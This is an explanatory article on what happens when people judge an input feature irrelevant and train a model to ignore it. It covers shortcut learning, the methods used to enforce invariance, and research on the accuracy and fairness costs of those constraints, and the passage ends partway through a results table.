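# When people declare a feature irrelevant and a model is trained to ignore it

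## How does a judgment that a feature is irrelevant get into a model?

In machine learning, a model is invariant to an aspect of its input if its output stays the same when that aspect changes. For example, a program that labels a photograph "dog" both in colour and in black and white is invariant to colour. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) defines a model g as invariant to a transformation t if g(t(x)) = g(x) for every input x. Some invariances arise by accident, but others arise because the people who build a model conclude that some property of the input should not affect the answer and set up the training so that it doesn't. If they are wrong, the model can no longer respond to a property that matters.

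A feature is anything in the input that a model could use, such as a colour, a word or a patient's age. The overseer is whoever decides which features should count, and may be a designer, an annotator or another model acting on their behalf. An irrelevance judgment is the overseer's decision that a feature should not change the output. An invariance constraint is any part of training that pushes the model to keep its output the same when that feature changes.

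### Why overseers want a model to ignore things

A model trained on examples learns to use whatever distinguishes the labels in those examples. Bell and Wang (2024) describe a standard case in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by relying on the ground, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut and the feature it uses spurious, meaning that the feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

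A shortcut can need very little of the input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues tested neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. From each picture they repeatedly removed the pixels that the network's confidence depended on least, until 5% remained. One network, which had labelled 92.5% of the full test pictures correctly, did equally well on the reduced ones and was slightly more confident. Four people labelled 19.2% of a sample of the reduced pictures correctly, whereas people get roughly 94% right on whole pictures. When the remaining 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the network's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance.

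Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the remnants. These did almost as well on the remnants of test pictures, and the researchers concluded that the patterns are real regularities in the collection. But a trained network had chosen which pixels to keep in every picture, including the test pictures, so the choice itself may partly reveal how that network classified the picture. A second copy of one design, trained separately on full pictures, labelled only about 26% of the first copy's remnants correctly.

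Newer models take shortcuts too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would account for some of that, but textual cues can also raise accuracy a lot. A small text-only model, which the same group trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, beat radiologists on that benchmark by more than 10% on average. *ASTERISM* (2026) covers 23 open models that accept several images at once. It includes an audit that removed questions that were too easy to answer from one image or from the text. On the removed questions, a single image typically recovered 78% of the accuracy gain from the full set of images, compared with 18% on the questions that remained.

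People declare features irrelevant for fairness as well as accuracy. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier of internet comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The word "gay" often appears in abusive comments in such training data, so the classifier had learned a real pattern but applied it to an innocent sentence. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives both motives, saying that a prediction should stay the same across identity terms for fairness and across image backgrounds for robustness.

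### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

An overseer who calls a feature irrelevant may have any of three things in mind.

- **Causal irrelevance:** the feature does not cause the label, so changing it would leave the true label as it was.
- **Predictive irrelevance:** the feature adds no information about the label to someone who already knows the other features. In symbols, P(Y | K, V) = P(Y | K), where Y is the label, V the feature in question and K the others.
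- **Normative irrelevance:** the model ought not to use the feature, whatever it causes or predicts.

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung disease, and that 80 of those 100 cough, as do 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Then 80 of the 260 coughing patients are ill, about 31%, compared with 20 of the 740 others, under 3%. Coughing is therefore good evidence of the disease, even though a syrup that stops the cough doesn't treat the lungs. An overseer who argued that the model should ignore coughing because it doesn't cause lung disease would discard that evidence.

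Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based Feature Selection*, give a fuller example with lung cancer as the label.

| Feature | Does it cause lung cancer? | Does it add information to the other features? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | Yes |
| Coughing | No, it is an effect | Yes |
| Allergy | No | Yes, alongside coughing |
| Yellow fingers | No, they come from smoking | No |

Allergy on its own has no connection with lung cancer, but it is another cause of coughing, so in a patient who coughs, an allergy makes cancer less likely. Yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer, but they add no information for a doctor who knows that the patient smokes. If the records leave out smoking, yellow fingers become informative again, so whether a feature is irrelevant to prediction depends on which other features the model keeps. A feature that helps prediction may still be judged irrelevant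 on normative grounds. Yu and colleagues count genetics among the causes of lung cancer, and it helps to predict the disease, but the overseer of an insurer's pricing model might still rule it out as unfair.

There is still a respectable argument for preferring features that cause the outcome. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) compares two predictors of Alzheimer's disease: a gene variant that helps to cause it, and a high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which results from it. If a model is used in a population where the gene variant is more common, the risk of disease given the variant can stay the same, but the risk given the tau level will probably change, because it depends on how common the disease is. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome may therefore fail in a new setting, but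 that is a poor reason to call it useless in the present one. In the paper's simulations on 100,000 artificial datasets, the best set of predictors for an outcome included its direct effects as well as its direct causes.

In language, causal and predictive tests of a feature's relevance can disagree in both directions. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with toy restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentence's sentiment. Now suppose that half of the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". No single word predicts the sentiment, but changing either word in a phrase reverses it. An overseer who screened words individually for correlation would discard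 all of them. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious features requires knowledge of the domain.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. One kind, such as a director's name in a film review, can be changed without affecting the label. The other kind, such as the word "not", is called spurious when a model relies on it too heavily, even though the label can't be determined without it. They distinguish the two by the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the true label would change if the feature did. This probability is low for the name and high for "not", and only a low probability justifies making a model invariant to the feature.

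Researchers seldom say which meaning of "spurious" they intend. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each one treated a correlation as spurious. The most common reason was that the correlation would not generalise to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could give several reasons, but only 4% appealed to causation. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

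### From judgment to constraint

The most direct method is to remove the feature from the input or overwrite it. Garg and colleagues use a version they call blindness, which replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. Swapping one listed term for another, such as "gay" for "straight", therefore cannot change the classifier's output. But the method leaves in other words that correlate with the listed terms, so "Christians go to church" still differs from "Jews go to temple" because "church" and "temple" remain.

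In **augmentation**, the overseer trains the model on altered copies of each example, all with the original's label. To make a classifier ignore colour, the overseer adds a grey copy of each photograph. Speicher and colleagues explain that this works because the alterations are random with respect to the label, so a model that reacted to them would only make its errors worse. The judgment that the feature is irrelevant enters when the overseer copies the label, because nobody checks whether the label still fits the altered example. Designers can also build some invariances, such as invariance to rotation, into the network's structure.

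**A penalty on pairs.** A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ only in one chosen respect. Garg and colleagues add a charge for any difference between the model's outputs on such a pair, so that training minimises

J(f(x), y) + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

where x is a comment, y its label, x′ the same comment with a different identity term, and J the ordinary training error. The function g gives the model's raw score before conversion into the probability f, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts. With a small λ the model can still use the feature at a price; with a very large one it practically cannot. Consistency training applies the same idea to chat models, for instance to make an answer the same with and without a user's hint.

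Often nobody can write the second example in the pair, because no simple edit turns a glowing review into a scathing one and leaves all else intact. Veitch and colleagues state the goal as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the unwanted factor Z had taken the value z. They approximate this with a penalty on the distance between the model's distribution of outputs for Z = 0 and its distribution for Z = 1. Which groups to compare depends on what causes what. The text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful, and if the factor and the votes are linked only through a common cause, the two distributions should match overall. A film reviewer's star rating shapes the text, so there the distributions should match among reviews with the same rating. An overseer who picks the wrong comparison may make the model discard more information than the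 invariance requires.

**A penalty on gradients.** Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an annotator to mark the parts of an input that should not matter. They then penalise the model's sensitivity at those places. For one example the extra term is

λ · Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked input element xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and ŷₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The derivative measures how far a small change in xᵢ would move the prediction. In a toy test, two rules separated a set of tiny coloured images equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other one. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to deletion because human marks "may be imprecise".

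**Removal from the activations.** The overseer can also leave the input alone and work on the activations, the lists of numbers into which a network converts it. One approach is adversarial. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a version in which a linear predictor tries to recover a concept, such as gender, while a transformation of the activations tries to prevent it. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the contest with a formula:

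r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is a vector of activations and μ is the average vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The subtraction then removes that part. Afterwards the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, which is mathematically equivalent to no linear classifier being able to predict the concept better than a constant guess. Of all the linear edits with that guarantee, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a two-valued concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, it removes at most one direction, and a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept in what remains.

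### Judgments that nobody wrote down

A list of words, an annotator's mask and a named concept are explicit judgments that other people can read and object to. Many irrelevance judgments are implicit, and these are harder to dispute because no one recalls making them.

Choosing a set of labels is enough to declare a feature irrelevant. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large public image collection, in which an angler holds up a fish. The correct label is "tench". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person", so the angler counts as background. People can also declare a feature irrelevant by choosing augmentations, the alterations made to training data. Speicher and colleagues observe that in self-supervised learning, where models train without human labels, researchers often select augmentations by how much they raise a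 validation score. A researcher who adds random colour changes for that reason has declared colour irrelevant without considering whether it is.

The most easily overlooked judgments come from omission. When an overseer lists the features a model may use, the model loses any feature the overseer forgot. Forgetting a feature on a list of what to ignore leaves it available, so at worst the model keeps using a shortcut. Editing works like a list of permitted features. When an annotator rewrites a review so that praise becomes complaint, every word left untouched appears once under each label. Training on such pairs teaches the model that those words have no bearing on the answer, though the annotator may only have meant to make the smallest change that worked.

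### The blind spot

An irrelevance judgment can be right for most inputs and wrong for a few. In many comments, swapping one identity term for another doesn't change how toxic the comment is. But Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is a familiar insult, while "That's so straight" is not. A classifier that must give both the same verdict will get at least one wrong, however much data it is trained on. Such cases make up a blind spot, the set of inputs for which the discarded feature should change the model's output but doesn't.

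Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In one variant of their method, they tried to avoid them by applying the penalty only to comments that raters had labelled non-toxic, reasoning that attacks on a particular group would mostly be among the toxic comments. This is sensible, but it is another guess about where the feature matters, and the usual check, a stress test, won't correct a bad guess. As Veitch and colleagues describe it, the tester alters the supposedly irrelevant part of an input and looks for a change in the prediction. If the model ignores the feature where it matters, the prediction stays the same when it should change, so the model passes.

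## What does it cost to ignore a feature that mattered?

The harm depends mainly on whether the kept features already contain the information that the discarded feature carries about the label. If they don't, the model has a minimum error that no amount of training data can lower. If they do, removing the feature is harmless given enough data and a flexible enough model. With limited data, removal can still make predictions worse, sometimes only for some groups.

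### When the discarded feature carries information

Developers often train models that output probabilities with log loss, a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Giving the true answer 50% costs 1 bit, and giving it 100% costs nothing. As before, Y is the label and K stands for the kept features, and Z is now the discarded one. The best possible predictor with access to everything outputs P(Y | K, Z), and its average loss is the conditional entropy, H(Y | K, Z). Without Z, the best possible output is P(Y | K), with an average loss of H(Y | K). The cost of ignoring Z is the difference:

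H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, Z) = I(Y; Z | K)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the label and the discarded feature. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Z is predictively irrelevant.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a good reason to use conditional mutual information here. The paper considers every measure that scores a feature by how much it lowers the best achievable loss. It requires only that recoding the label, without losing anything relevant to the feature, doesn't raise the feature's score. When the label has three or more possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor, though other measures also meet it for two-valued labels.

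In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the risk of lung disease is about 31% for those who cough and under 3% for the others. If coughing is a model's only input, its best average loss is 0.364 bits per patient. If an overseer removes that input, the best average loss rises by 0.105 bits to 0.469. The model's accuracy stays at 90%, because most coughing patients are healthy and so the most likely diagnosis is "healthy" for every patient, with or without the input. But suppose a clinic scans everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 20%. With coughing as an input, the clinic scans 260 people, including 80 of the 100 who are ill. Without it, every patient has an estimated risk of 10%, so the clinic scans nobody.

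The formula gives an average over all cases, so the result can be tiny even when the blind spot is severe. Suppose a feature matters in only one case in a hundred, but in those cases it determines a label that is otherwise a coin toss. A model that ignores the feature can only guess in those cases, yet the average loss is 0.01 bits and accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which few overseers would notice.

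### A minimum error rate

For classification, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the smallest error that an invariance constraint allows. Mathematicians call a set of inputs that an invariant model must treat alike an orbit. If the true labels within an orbit differ, the model does best by choosing the most probable one, and it then gets the rest of the orbit wrong. Adding up these unavoidable mistakes gives

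error ≥ Σ_G [P(G) − max_y P(G, y)]

where G runs over the orbits, P(G) is the probability that an input falls in G, and P(G, y) is the probability that it falls in G and has the label y.

Their smallest example has four inputs in two pairs, and the model must treat the members of each pair alike. The inputs in the first pair have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The inputs in the second pair share a label and have a total probability of 0.3, so the model can get both right. In the first pair, it does best by choosing the label of the input with probability 0.4, which makes it wrong on the other. Its error is therefore at least 0.3, whereas a model without the constraint could make no errors. A flexible enough invariant model can reach this minimum, but more data won't reduce the error further.

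If "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" have different correct labels, a classifier that must rate them alike makes the fewest errors by using the label that fits the more common comment, so it mislabels the rarer one. When the task is to predict a number, the best invariant prediction is the average of the correct values over the orbit, the set of inputs the model must treat alike. The mean squared error is then at least the average variance of the correct values within orbits.

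Wang and colleagues distinguish three relations between a constraint and the truth and illustrate them with digits. Suppose a model must ignore whether an image is upside down.

- **Correct:** a 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so the constraint agrees with the labels.
- **Incorrect:** a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the constraint forces a mistake on one or the other.
- **Extrinsic:** a 4 turned upside down looks like nothing in the data. The constraint ties the 4 to an input that never occurs, so it contradicts no label.

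One constraint can be all three, on different inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this with a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. On printed digits, its accuracy could in theory be at most 50% on 6s and 9s and 90% overall. It scored 63% on 6s, 76% on 9s and 92.5% overall. An ordinary network scored 95%, 96% and 96.6%, respectively. They suggest that the invariant network beat the limit because in some fonts an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6.

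Handwritten digits differ more, and the invariant network reached 94% accuracy on handwritten 6s, against 98% for the ordinary network. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, prefer to treat 6 and 9 as distinct shapes that look alike. On that view, the constraint makes them harder to tell apart but doesn't strictly contradict any label. The invariant network's largest loss on handwriting was on 2s, where accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because a flipped 2 resembles a 5. An overseer thinking only of 6 and 9 could easily have missed the loss on 2s.

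The theory also worked for a simulated robot. Its controller had a built-in left–right symmetry, so mirroring the scene mirrored the action. This is a form of equivariance, in which the output changes in step with the input instead of staying the same. The symmetry is right for stacking one block on another, but wrong for sorting, where the red cube always goes left and the yellow triangle always goes right. If a fraction c of the tasks were stacking, the success rate could be at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to that limit.

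In these classification tasks, the unavoidable mistakes stay within the orbits where labels conflict. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards which actions to take, the errors can spread further. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a grid world in which the researchers rotated the goal by 90° but left the obstacles in place. The difference in value between a position and its rotated counterpart was largest around the obstacles, but it extended into the surrounding cells because a position's value depends on where one can go from it. As a result, a network with the rotation symmetry built in chose poor moves.

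### When the feature adds nothing and removing it still hurts

An extrinsic constraint doesn't contradict any label, so it sets no minimum error, but Wang and colleagues show that it can still hurt performance. In another version of the sorting task, different shades of grey marked the left and right sides of the workspace, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. A symmetric controller could in principle have used the shades to tell the sides apart, but it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

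Ignoring a feature can make a problem harder even when the feature adds no information beyond what the model keeps. Take four points with three coordinates each: (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) have one label, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) have the other. The sign of the third coordinate gives the label. The first two coordinates also determine it, because the label depends on whether their signs match, so the third sign adds no information and I(Y; Z | K) is zero. But if a linear model has to ignore the third sign, it gets at most three of the four points right, because no straight line in the plane of the first two coordinates separates the labels.

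In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that discarding a feature can similarly reduce accuracy even when a linear model could predict the target exactly without it. They studied linear regression without noise, in which the kept features fully determine both the target y and a spurious feature s. The model has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. They assumed that training picks the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent, the usual training method, does in simple cases.

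Suppose the truth is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the spurious feature is s = x₁ + αx₂ for some number α. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s puts a weight of 2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, so its sum of squared weights is 4. A model with s can put a weight of 1 on x₁ and 1 on s, which fits equally well with a sum of 2. It predicts x₁ + s, which equals 2x₁ + αx₂.

The two models agree on the training example but differ on x₂, which never varied in training. The true weight on x₂ is 2. The model without s implicitly gives x₂ a weight of 0, and the model with s gives it a weight of α. Removing s therefore raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a true value of 4, and the model without s predicts 2. If α = 1, the model with s predicts 3, so removing s raises the error. If α = −1, it predicts 1, so removing s lowers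 the error.

Khani and Liang's general result is that

error with s − error without s = w²B − 2wA

where the errors are mean squared errors and w is the weight on s. B measures how much s varies, in the test data, along directions that the training data never covered, and A measures how s and y vary together along those directions. Removing s hurts when the right-hand side is negative. In the example, if x₂ has a mean square of 1 in the test data, the expression is α² − 4α, which gives the same range for α.

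The test data come into this formula, so one removal can help some people and harm others. In a second example the target is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, s is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, and again only x₁ varies in training. The model with s implicitly gives x₂ the correct weight of 2, but gives x₃ a weight of −2. The model without s gives both a weight of 0. Removal therefore hurts a group whose members differ mostly in x₂ and helps one whose members differ mostly in x₃. (Khani and Liang's text states the two directions the other way round, but their own weights give this result.)

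They also proved that removing s can hurt even under two conditions commonly thought to make it safe: entirely separate features determine s and the target, or s and the target are statistically independent in both training and test data. In either case, with enough features and too few examples to cover them, one can construct test data on which removing s helps and other test data on which it hurts. An overseer therefore can't tell what effect a removal will have from the feature and the label alone.

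### Experiments on photographs and comments

Khani and Liang checked whether nonlinear networks behave similarly. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, and trained a small network on 1,000 of them to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version of the network received only the photograph, and the other also received a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings. In CelebA, someone with earrings is almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. Removing the entry did not change the photographs, so any visible earrings were still there.

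| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings entry | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

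Overall accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy in individual groups changed by up to 26 points. It fell for people who fitted the pattern and rose for those who didn't. Many overseers would accept that tradeoff, particularly since the network with the entry was fragile. Its accuracy fell to 66.7% when the researchers chose the worse of the two possible entries for each person.

They also took Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms and trained a toxicity classifier on 500 of them. Replacing the terms with a placeholder lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also made accuracy on toxic comments more even across identity terms, shrinking the largest gap between terms from 70.1 points to 28.4. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic comments containing it rose by 19.

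That drop has more than one cause. Khani and Liang noticed that some comments are toxic with one identity term and not with another, so a classifier that ignores the term loses real information. They also found biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a comment saying only that a user is gay. A classifier that stops reproducing such labels has lower measured accuracy but is no worse at the task the overseer had in mind.

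Khani and Liang address the scarcity of data with robust self-training, which uses unlabelled examples. The overseer first trains a model with the spurious feature and uses it to label a large unlabelled collection. A second model, which has no access to the feature, then trains on both the true labels and these predicted ones. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the second model would learn from the unlabelled examples that the predicted labels change by α for each unit of x₂, so it would match the first model's predictions without using s. They proved that this works in the linear setting, given enough unlabelled data.

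On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost point of accuracy, and the second model kept most of the gains for the groups that broke the pattern. This is better than the linear theory predicts, because under that theory the two models would agree on every group. Self-training helped less on the toxic comments, raising accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%. The second model can learn only what it can work out from the kept features, so if the discarded feature held information missing from those features, the predicted labels will look partly random to it.

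Accuracy can also fall simply because the feature was removed clumsily. In the Stanford AI Lab post's example from sport recognition, removing signs of gender from a picture also damaged the image of the barbell. Incomplete edits to text have a similar effect.

### When augmentation helps and when it hurts

Lawrence and colleagues asked whether augmentation can do harm even if the overseer is right that the true function ignores the transformation. They studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their inputs have d dimensions. The transformation leaves d₀ of them unchanged, and the true function uses only those d₀. Training on every transformed copy of each example is equivalent to deleting the other d − d₀ dimensions.

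With n examples, and d smaller than n − 1, augmentation always helps. As the penalty on weights goes to zero, the expected errors are

- without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1)
- with augmentation: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 100 examples, 50 dimensions, 10 of them invariant, and a noise variance of 1, augmentation cuts the error from 1.02 to 0.11. The true weights on the other 40 dimensions are zero, and estimating them only adds noise.

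Averaging an ordinary model's predictions over transformed copies of the input at test time is not a safe substitute for augmentation during training. If the invariant and non-invariant dimensions are strongly correlated, the error of the averaged predictions can grow without limit, even though augmentation would have helped.

Augmentation can increase error when there are more dimensions than examples, as in most neural networks. When data are scarce, a non-invariant dimension that correlates strongly with an invariant one is a useful substitute for it, and augmentation makes it unusable. In a simulation with 100 examples, 500 dimensions, 200 invariant dimensions and 50 strong correlations between the two kinds, augmentation increased the error. Even without such correlations, if augmentation leaves about as many dimensions as there are examples, an unpenalised model fits the noise exactly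 and its error on new data becomes very large.

Results on real datasets were also mixed. ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional models of objects in 40 categories, mostly in standard orientations. Training on randomly rotated objects lowered accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%, even though rotating a chair doesn't change what it is. Orientation was evidently a useful clue to the category, even if a perfect model wouldn't have needed it. On a collection of small molecules that also come in standard orientations, training on random rotations reduced the error in predicting polarisability by about a quarter. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how well orientation predicts the label, and they propose a test for that.

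### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A model that loses one spurious feature may rely more on those that remain. Khani and Liang give an example with y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and two spurious features, s₁ = x₁ − 3x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − 3x₃. In the single training example, x₁ is 1 and x₂ and x₃ are 0, so both spurious features equal 1. The model with the smallest weights that fits this example puts 2/3 on each of x₁, s₁ and s₂. If the overseer removes s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1. The implied weight on x₃ then moves from −2 to 0, closer to its true value of 2, but the implied weight on x₂, which should also be 2, moves further away, from −2 to −3.

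On CelebA the effect was small. The lipstick network initially had entries for both hair colour and earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick, already the group with the lowest accuracy, from 37.0% to 33.3%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls this pattern bias substitution and cites a 2023 vision study by Li and colleagues, in which training against one labelled shortcut made networks rely more on a second, unlabelled one. Penalising several known shortcuts at once can bring the model's correlation with all of them close to zero, but it does nothing about unlisted ones. An overseer who measures only the listed feature may therefore record a success even though the model's errors now come from other shortcuts.

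### What a good constraint saves

Building in a correct invariance can greatly reduce the data a model needs. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that, for a standard family of regression methods, building in a correct invariance to a finite set of transformations effectively multiplies the number of examples by the size of the set. For example, quarter turns and mirror images produce eight versions of each picture, so if the label doesn't depend on them, building in that invariance makes 1,000 pictures about as useful as 8,000. Lawrence and colleagues point out that theoretical results of this kind almost always assume that every transformed version is equally likely, which wasn't true of any of the benchmark collections they measured.

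The constraint also protects against changes in the data. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects in ModelNet40, the network trained on upright objects fell to 16.9% accuracy, while the one trained on rotated objects scored 62.4%. Whether augmentation hurts therefore depends on whether the model will be used on rotated objects.

Even an extrinsic constraint can help. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, which preceded the digit and robot experiments, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. When the camera was above the ducks and at an angle, rotating the picture was not the same as rotating the ducks, so invariance to picture rotation was only approximately correct. Networks with that invariance still outperformed ordinary ones, most clearly when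 training data were scarce.

The researchers then made the constraint incorrect by reversing the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This doesn't change the answer for turns of 0° and 180°, which were a quarter of the cases. An invariant network could get at most half of the rest right, so its accuracy could be no higher than 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. The invariant network reached that limit, and the ordinary network did better.

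Whether a doubtful constraint is worth imposing therefore depends partly on the amount of data. With few examples, a constraint that is wrong for one input in a hundred may prevent far more errors than it causes. As data accumulate, an ordinary model can learn the true part of the invariance from examples, so the constraint prevents fewer errors. Any harm the constraint does only because data are scarce also shrinks. Khani and Liang saw this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the gap between networks with and without the spurious feature narrowed as they added training examples. However, collecting more data does not remove the errors forced by conflicting labels.

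## How well can people tell which features matter?

An invariance constraint depends on people correctly judging which features are irrelevant. One large study tested the common rule of keeping the features that cause the outcome and discarding the rest.

### Keeping only the causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's dataset covered several domains, such as regions, schools or types of insurance. The researchers trained models on some domains, then tested them on those domains and on one left out of training.

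The researchers sorted each task's features with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal," included these features and those whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. They called features that the outcome affects anti-causal. The rest had no evident causal link to the outcome.

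In the diabetes task, models predicted whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains were racial groups. Nastl and Hardt labelled only four of the 25 features as causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. They added 13 more, including body mass index, diet and exercise, to form an arguably causal set of 17. They did not label these 13 as plainly causal because people with diabetes often change their habits, and insulin can make them gain weight. Six other features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, and the last two were the person's state and the survey year. A model limited to the causal set therefore could not use body mass index or high blood pressure.

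| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High or low income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answer in an online exercise | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

A theoretical argument supports such a strict selection. Suppose the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and those causes produce it in the same way in every domain. Then a model that uses only the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the other features change. But if the new domain differs only mildly from the old ones, a model that also uses symptoms can do much better.

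In all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar domains and the new one, followed by models with the arguably causal features and then models with only the causal features. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly more in the new domain than the accuracy of models with every feature. It fell less only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model again predicted the most common label.

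Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. This happened even though the anti-causal features on their own were no better than a constant guess in the familiar domains, and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks.

The most useful results for an overseer come from removing one feature at a time. Nastl and Hardt had seen no obvious causal link between whether people vote and their opinions on abortion, gun control, or which party is better on pollution. Removing opinions of this kind significantly lowered accuracy in the new region. They suggest that such opinions may identify groups that differ in how strongly they see voting as a civic duty. Marital status also helped predict income, and the choice of hospital helped predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An overseer who kept only causes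 would have discarded all of these features.

Part of the result, however, is due to the number of features rather than which ones were chosen. Five features out of 7,491 would probably do badly no matter how well someone chose them. Deleting features at random rarely helped either. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets in 14 of the tasks, and in 13 of those tasks no subset significantly beat the full set.

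The exception was the online exercise, where some subsets did better at new schools than the full set. All of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, which was the only feature worth discarding in these experiments. Nastl and Hardt had labelled the skill causal because it obviously affects whether a student gets the answer right, but the mix of skills differed a lot between the training schools and the new ones.

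### How large the differences are

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, ran five training methods on eight of these datasets with the same three sets of features. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the ordinary neural network minimise average error. Group DRO minimises error in the worst training domain. IRM and VREx impose a form of invariance. IRM looks for a representation of the input for which one classifier is best in every domain, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains.

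| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
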